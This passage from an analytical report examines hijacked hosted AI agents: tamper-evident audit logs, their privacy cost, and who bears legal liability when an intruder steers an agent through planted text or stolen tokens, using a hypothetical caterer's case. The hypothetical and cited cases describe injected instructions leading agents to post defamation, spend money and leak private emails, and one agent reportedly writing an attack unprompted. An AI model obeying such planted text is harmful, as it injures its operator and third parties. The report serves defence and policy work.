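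| Agent | Morning-plan, with the versions of its instructions and memory | Whether someone had changed the agent beforehand |
| Session | Run 4182, started by the timer at 08:00 | Whether a person or a schedule started the run |
| Origin of the instruction | Ann's standing instructions; an invitation from an outside address | Whether a stranger's text could have prompted the action |
| Tool call | The exact message sent to Slack, and whether anyone approved it | What the agent did |

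The person's identity should come from the verified login or recorded permission, because a stored run can name the wrong user, as at LangSmith.

The origin of the instruction is the hardest to record, because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's action to the sentence that caused it. But the platform can list every piece of text that reached the model before the action, including memory entries, and record where each came from. If the list contains only Ann's messages, an investigator can rule out an instruction planted in outside text during that run, and if it also contains the invitation, the investigator can check the invitation for one.

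The agent must not be able to change the log. A broker or other program outside the agent should log each request as it passes through. The MJ Rathbun case shows that the operator shouldn't be able to delete the log either. And since the provider may be at fault, someone should be able to check that it hasn't altered the log.

A chain of fingerprints allows this check. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering entry 50 breaks the match with entry 51. The provider could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, so it sends the newest one to an outside party every hour. If it then rewrites an older entry, its recalculated fingerprints won't match the outside party's copy. The chain can't be used to detect an entry that was false when the provider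 first wrote it.

Common rules for such records are still being discussed. The Internet Engineering Task Force held an exploratory session on tracing what agents do and on whose behalf at its recent meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan (2026), *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*.

### What the records cost in privacy

Flanagan also asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how doing so affects the people they act for. A complete log of Ann's agent would be close to a diary, covering her mail, her appointments and her private requests. An intruder might want that log more than anything in the agent's memory.

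The leak of Moltbook's owner records was a small example of this danger. Owners' X names were already public on their agents' profiles, but the leak linked them to email addresses, which Wiz notes were meant to be private. The later login improves recovery by collecting email addresses from more owners, so a similar leak would expose more people.

A provider can reduce the risk by splitting the log. The main part can use a code in place of Ann's name and store fingerprints of messages instead of their text. The list matching codes to names can be kept in a separate system that requires two people to open it. In a dispute, Ann can produce her copy of a message, and the investigator can check it against the fingerprint. Each fingerprint should include a random value, because otherwise someone could identify a short message by trying likely ones. But a guilty operator may refuse to produce the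 text or claim to have lost it, so the provider should keep the full content of actions such as payments and public posts.

Deleting old entries also limits the damage, but deleting them too soon destroys evidence. In the Drift case, about five months passed between the first intrusion and the thefts from customers, so if logs had been kept for only 30 days, the record of that intrusion would have been gone before anyone knew to look for it. A provider might keep full text for a few months and the fingerprints and tool names for a year or more.

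A platform that can identify an operator doesn't have to do so publicly. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator but chose not to publish them, because he didn't want a witch hunt. A platform could likewise give an operator's name only to a court or an independent investigator, and tell the operator when it does, unless a court forbids it. This would protect people who have good reasons for running an agent anonymously, but victims would have to wait for a legal process while the agent's posts continued to spread. The platform can suspend the agent in the meantime without revealing who runs it.

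## Who answers for what a hijacked agent did

Even when the logs show that an intruder controlled the agent, someone still bears the loss. In a hypothetical case, Ann, a self-employed caterer in California, uses a hosted agent that can access her email, her personal debit card and her account on a public forum. An intruder hijacks the agent and falsely posts that Ben, a rival caterer, knowingly served spoiled fish. The intruder also buys goods for $1,020 with Ann's card, has them shipped elsewhere, and forwards to a stranger the emails in which Carla, a client, described the illness her menu had to accommodate.

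The intruder is liable for all of this and has probably committed several crimes, but that seldom helps Ben or Carla much. Finding the person may take subpoenas to more than one company, as the search for MJ Rathbun's operator showed, and the person may turn out to be abroad or penniless. So the people who lost something will seek compensation from Ann, the provider and the company that made the model.

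As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on how these three should share the loss from a hijacked agent. The closest decisions concern software that nobody hijacked. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about a refund.

### What operators have agreed to

Under Moltbook's original five rules, agents were responsible for their own posts and owners were expected to monitor them, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Within days of buying the site in March 2026, Meta replaced the rules with formal terms that make each user "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do. This applies "irrespective of whether such actions or omissions were intended", according to the terms quoted in AIChief's *Moltbook's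 New AI Rules*. Both articles are second-hand, and AiNews wrote its article with ChatGPT's help, but they agree with the Business Insider report that Digital Today summarises.

Neither passage makes an exception for hijacking. Ann would still have an argument against being held responsible if the intruder had copied her agent key and posted directly, because her agent would have done nothing. If planted text steered the agent, the post was an action by her agent that she didn't intend, which the new wording covers.

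OpenAI's terms for Dots are more recent. *Apps Used At Own Risk*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, dates the change to 30 September 2026. The 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for the actions dots take and the content dots share "on your behalf". Users must also set suitable limits, review what their dots do, watch their accounts and promptly report payment errors to the bank. The clauses on dots make no exception for hijacking.

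OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, also make Ann "responsible for all activities that occur under your account". That phrase isn't limited to actions on her behalf, which matters because she could argue that a dot obeying an intruder isn't acting for her. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain the same rule for companies and require them to report unauthorised access promptly.

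If the fault was OpenAI's, Ann can recover little under these terms. They cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or what she paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. A full year on the $20 plan comes to $240. The terms also exclude damages for lost data, profits and goodwill, and send most disputes to individual arbitration unless she opts out within 30 days of opening the account. These provisions apply only as far as the law permits, and California law, which governs the terms, doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury.

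These terms bind only Ann and the provider. Ben and Carla never agreed to them, and Ann's promise to OpenAI doesn't reduce what her bank owes her. The terms can still affect who pays in the end. If Ben sued OpenAI over Ann's use of the service, Ann would have to cover OpenAI's costs if she were a business customer, but not if she were a private one. Which of these a caterer is could be disputed if she uses a personal subscription for work.

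### Whether Ann bought the goods

The shop has shipped the goods and wants to treat Ann as the buyer. In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

*Section 9*, as enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature, attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone relying on the record can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure identified the sender. Even then, the record's effect depends on the circumstances and on what the parties had agreed.

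The Act's drafters wrote in their comments that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, such as a computer programmed to reorder stock, which they regarded as the person's tool. Under another section, two such programs can form a contract without any human knowing about it. So if Ann's agent misjudges her taste and buys an ugly tablecloth, the order probably counts as hers.

The drafters also allowed a person to prove forgery, and they expected some buyers to blame a hacker. Ann should win if she can show that the intruder copied a token and placed the order from another computer, because then neither she nor her tool acted.

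A planted instruction is harder to classify. Ann's tool placed the order with access she gave it, but it did so for a stranger, and the Act has no rule for that. The better comparison seems to be with someone who uses another person's signature stamp on a contract that the owner never signed. A shop could reply that Ann built a tool that anyone can operate by writing to it.

Retailers have begun to set their own rules on who is responsible for an agent's actions. SlashGear reports that Target's terms, for example, treat what an agent does on a customer's behalf as the customer's own act. This still leaves room for dispute over whether a hijacked agent is acting on the customer's behalf.

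### Whether the bank refunds her

Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. Under the rule's official text and commentary (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The intruder had no authority and kept the goods, so the purchase seems to have been unauthorised.

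But the rule makes an exception if the consumer gave the person who made the transfer the card, code or other means of access. If Ann gives her card to a colleague to buy flour and the colleague also buys a television, Ann is fully liable, unless she had already told her bank that the colleague could no longer use it. If a thief tricks her out of the card, any transfer the thief makes is unauthorised. A hijacked agent has features of both cases, because Ann willingly gave her card to the agent but not to the intruder.

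The result depends on who "initiated" the payment. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent can't be the colleague in this example, but the provider could be. A bank might say that Ann gave her card to the provider, whose system then exceeded its authority. Ann would say that the intruder initiated the payment, using the provider's system only as a tool.

The difference can be large. Suppose Ann learns on Monday that her card details have been stolen, and the intruder spends $120 on Tuesday and $900 on Thursday. She can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. If she reports it later, she can lose up to $500, as the CFPB explains with a similar example. The table assumes that copied details count as a stolen card and that the bank blocks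 the card as soon as she reports the theft.

| When Ann tells the bank | Spent by then | What she pays if the purchases were unauthorised | What she pays if the provider "exceeded its authority" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | $120 | $50 | $120 |
| Friday | $1,020 | $500 | $1,020 |

In the Friday row, she would owe $50 for the first two days plus the $900 that followed, but the limit caps the total at $500. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. A consumer who wrote a PIN on the card keeps the same protection under the official commentary, so a bank couldn't charge Ann more for giving her agent weak instructions.

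Lawyers for the payments industry lean towards the last column. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the matter as largely settled: customers who let a person or an AI use their credentials must bear the resulting losses, unless they had already told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), which came out of a two-day meeting of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, says only that the limits on consumers' losses "may not apply". Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns instead that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes without realising it.

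Goodwin's examples involve agents that choose badly, such as one that books a flight with an impossibly short connection. The comparison to the colleague with the television fits those. When a stranger steers the agent or copies its token, theft is the closer comparison, and the case for a refund is much stronger than "largely settled" suggests. But the CFPB hasn't said so. Chargeflow (2026), which sells payment-dispute tools, looked in November and found no CFPB guidance on AI agents.

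A credit card would put Ann in a somewhat different position. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, counts a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct led others to believe the person could act for the cardholder. According to Chargeflow, this test is unproven for AI agents. In practice, the card networks' rules often matter more, because the networks have voluntarily promised that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions.

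Business accounts have less protection. According to Goodwin, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for commercial payment orders and wire transfers, and a payment made in good faith under that procedure generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company whose agent holds valid bank credentials could therefore lose the full amount of an unauthorised payment.

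When a card payment is reversed, the shop usually bears the loss. A large retailer can shift it by contract to the company that runs the agent, but a small one seldom has the bargaining power. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees may pay through new channels, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), that lack the protections of card payments.

Tech Policy Press' *Surprise, the One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* considers an injected instruction that makes an agent send away $500 in cryptocurrency, and concludes that probably no one is liable under current law. That may well be right for cryptocurrency, but it is too pessimistic for debit card payments.

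### The false post

Ben's claim is for defamation. He has to show that someone published a false and damaging statement about him, and American law requires the publication to be deliberate or negligent. The intruder published the post deliberately. Because Ann didn't, Ben would have to prove that her carelessness allowed it, for example by showing that she ignored a warning to replace a leaked key. If the flaw was in the provider's database, his claim against her will probably fail.

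Ann's legal position changes once she knows about the post, because someone who knowingly leaves a defamatory statement up in a place they control can become liable for its continued publication. She should save a copy as evidence, then delete the post, or report it if she is locked out.

The forum's provider has a strong defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else wrote. The defence applies even if poor security let the wrong person write the post, at least when the claim is for defamation. Ben can ask the forum to remove the post and preserve its logs, but he is unlikely to get damages from the provider.

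That defence is weaker for a company whose model wrote the accusation than for one whose agent only delivered what the intruder typed. The intruder might, for example, have told the agent only to "ruin Ben's reputation", leaving the model to invent the spoiled fish. The law is unsettled on whether Section 230 protects a company against claims over its own model's output. Ben would also have to show that the company was at fault, which is difficult when a stranger asked for the lie.

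Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies equally to Ann, the provider and the model's maker. It would have mattered if the operator of MJ Rathbun had been sued there, because the operator said the agent wrote its attack unprompted.

AB 316 helps Ben much less in a hijacking, because Ann's defence is that a person took over her agent, not that the agent acted alone. The law also expressly allows defendants to argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It creates no new liability, so Ben still has to prove his case against each defendant.

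### The forwarded emails

Carla's complaint is easiest to analyse in Europe, so suppose that Ann's business is in Madrid. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Ann is the controller of Carla's data, because she decides why and how to use it. The provider is normally a processor, which handles the data for her. Both must protect it with security appropriate to the risk. (If Ann had used the agent purely for her private life, the GDPR wouldn't apply to her, but it would still apply to the provider.)

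AMLEGALS, a law firm, warns operators that if a malicious post tricks an agent into uploading files, "that is your data incident", and that they would probably fail the test of reasonable security. The first claim is right, but the second is too quick. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the court also put the burden on the controller to prove that its measures were suitable, and accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage. Ann would have to show why an agent that reads strangers' messages also needed access to Carla's medical details.

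The duty to give notice doesn't depend on fault. A provider that discovers the breach must tell Ann without undue delay. Under the regulation as adopted, she has 72 hours from learning of the breach to inform the data protection authority, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. She must also tell Carla if the risk is high, as it probably is with details of an illness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours, but it is safer to plan for 72.

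Carla can claim compensation from Ann, the provider or both. The provider, as a processor, is liable only if it broke its own duties under the regulation or went outside the controller's instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, each owes Carla the whole amount, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other. Carla therefore doesn't have to work out whether a stored token or a careless setting let the intruder in. The model's maker may be a further processor working for the provider. If so, the same rule applies to it, but Carla has no claim against the maker for a flaw in the provider's database.

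### What Europe's new product liability rules add

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect, even without proof of negligence, and weak cybersecurity can be a defect. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms, and it owes the victim just as much if a hacker exploited the defect. The maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product.

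On paper, the directive imposes the liability on providers that critics of the American rules want, but it wouldn't cover any of the harms in Ann's case. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, damage to reputation or breaches of privacy as such. If the intruder had also wiped Ann's family photographs, she could claim for their loss.

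The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw's volunteers would probably be exempt, but a company that sold a hosted service built on OpenClaw would not. A flaw disclosed in 2025 or 2026 can lead to a claim under the new rules only if the provider puts the faulty product on the market after those rules start to apply.

### Who should answer

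Existing law therefore divides the loss more by type of harm than by who was at fault. Legal scholars have proposed more general principles, though mostly for accidents and insecure software rather than hijacked agents. Two flaws from 2026 are useful for testing these principles. One, at LangSmith, let a stranger put another customer's name on a run, and the operator could not have seen the flaw. The other was an overly broad default role in Amazon's AgentCore, which the operator could change and which AWS says it had warned against using in production.

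#### The operator, because it deployed the agent

Anat Lior argued in a 2020 article, *AI Entities as AI Agents*, that the law should treat an AI system like an agent working for a principal. The principal would be strictly liable for any harm it causes, much as an employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Moltbook's and OpenAI's terms also tend to put responsibility on the principal. There is good reason to hold Ann responsible, since she chose what to connect, benefits from the agent's work, and is the one person Ben can easily find. An operator who is never liable for an agent's acts also has little reason to limit them.

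In the LangSmith case, though, holding Ann liable wouldn't help her prevent the attack. She couldn't inspect the server's code, and the intruder didn't need her agent. At most, she would connect fewer services, which would reduce the damage. The comparison with employment also fails, since an employer doesn't normally answer for an impostor wearing the company's uniform.

The principle works better for AgentCore. A company that gave a public-facing agent the default role despite being warned took a risk with other people's data. It could have written a narrower role, and only it knew which agents held sensitive records.

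#### The provider, because it alone could fix the flaw

Michael D. Scott made the case for suing software vendors in a 2008 article, *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*. An example shows the economic argument for liability. Suppose a platform with 10,000 operators has a hidden flaw, each operator has a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 because of it, and a $500 review would find it. The expected loss is $2 per operator, so no single operator would pay for the review even if the provider allowed one. Across all 10,000 operators, the expected loss is $20,000, or 40 times the cost of the review. A provider that had to bear the losses would order the review.

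Contracts can weaken this incentive. With the same figures, a cap of $100 per operator halves the provider's expected bill to $10,000, still far more than the $500 cost of fixing the flaw. But if operators have to bring their claims separately and only one in 100 does, the expected bill falls to $100, and the provider saves money by leaving the flaw alone. Rules against joint claims may therefore matter more than the cap.

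LangSmith is the clearest case for this position, because only LangChain could fix the flaw. AgentCore is a less clear case. AWS could also correct the default for everyone, but if it had to pay every customer who ignored a warning, customers would have little reason to read warnings. Full liability would also hurt small providers most. A site like Moltbook couldn't have compensated 17,000 owners, so a right to sue it would have been worth little unless it had insurance.

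#### Whoever controlled the part that failed

Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) that the loss from an accident should fall on whoever was best placed to compare its cost with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. Applied to hosted agents, this test would divide responsibility by parts of the system. The provider would answer for isolating customers from each other, protecting stored credentials and verifying who makes each request. The operator would answer for what it connected to the agent, whom it let the agent take instructions from and which warnings it ignored.

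Under this test, LangChain would be responsible for the first flaw. For AgentCore, responsibility would depend on whether the customer deployed its agent before or after AWS added its warning. A company with its own cloud engineers could fairly bear more of a later loss than a small company that ran the single command AWS recommended.

This approach struggles with planted text, because several parties have partial control. The model's maker can train the model to resist it, the provider can separate strangers' words from the operator's commands, and the operator can deny email access to an agent that reads a forum. None of them alone can rule out the attack. An operator who picked a weak model to save money should bear more of the loss than one who used the strongest available, but no formula determines each party's share.

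Another objection is that Ben and Carla can't see which part failed, and the provider holds most of the evidence. The GDPR's arrangement solves this problem well. Each responsible party owes the victim the full amount, and the parties then divide it among themselves according to how much control each had. With that addition, the third position is the most convincing of the three. It makes the provider pay for hidden flaws, which only the provider can find, and still gives operators a reason to act on warnings. The drawback is that disputes between operators and providers will be longer and more technical, though both are better equipped for them than Carla is.

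### What to arrange beforehand

Ann can limit her loss most easily by giving the agent its own card or account with a small balance. If that card or account holds $200, an intruder can't spend $1,020, however a court reads Regulation E. Goodwin recommends that services also let users set the type of purchase, the maximum amount, the permitted shops and the timing, and that they pause for confirmation when a shop or amount is unusual. Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to register, enforce the limits users set and record each transaction. A company that follows Visa's rules avoids Visa's fines, but its customers can still bring claims against it.

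If something goes wrong, Ann should tell her bank as well as the provider. Under Regulation E, both the $50 liability limit and the end of an agent's authority depend on notice to the bank, and switching off the agent in an app doesn't count as notice.

Insurance can cover what limits don't, particularly a claim like Ben's or the cost of notifying clients. However, a policy may cover break-ins but not payments or messages that the policyholder's own system sent. An operator should ask the insurer, in writing, whether the policy covers an agent that followed a stranger's instruction. A provider should ask whether its policy is large enough for a flaw that affects every customer on the same day.

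Terms of service could also address hijacking explicitly. A fair clause would make the operator responsible for what the agent does under the operator's instructions and permissions, and the provider responsible for failures of isolation, identity checks and credential storage. It would list the default settings that are unsafe for public use and require the provider to show that warning when someone deploys an agent, not only in the documentation. It would also entitle an operator to the relevant logs in a dispute. Access to those logs would also expose many of the false hijacking claims that a provider might fear the clause would invite.

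Providers and operators should each have a duty to report intrusions to the other. OpenAI's clause on unauthorised access requires business customers to notify OpenAI promptly. A provider could promise to warn operators within 72 hours of finding signs of an intrusion, which would match the GDPR's deadline. This would give operators time to cancel keys that the provider can't cancel itself. The promise should cover suspected as well as confirmed theft, because confirmation can come late, as it did at Context AI, and a stolen token is most useful to the thief while its owner doesn't know about the theft.

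Providers also need a deadline for fixing flaws that outsiders report before anyone exploits them. LangChain fixed its flaw in hours, while AWS took months to narrow its default role. Security researchers commonly give providers 90 days before publishing a flaw. A provider that can't fix a flaw in that time can still tell its customers which setting to change.
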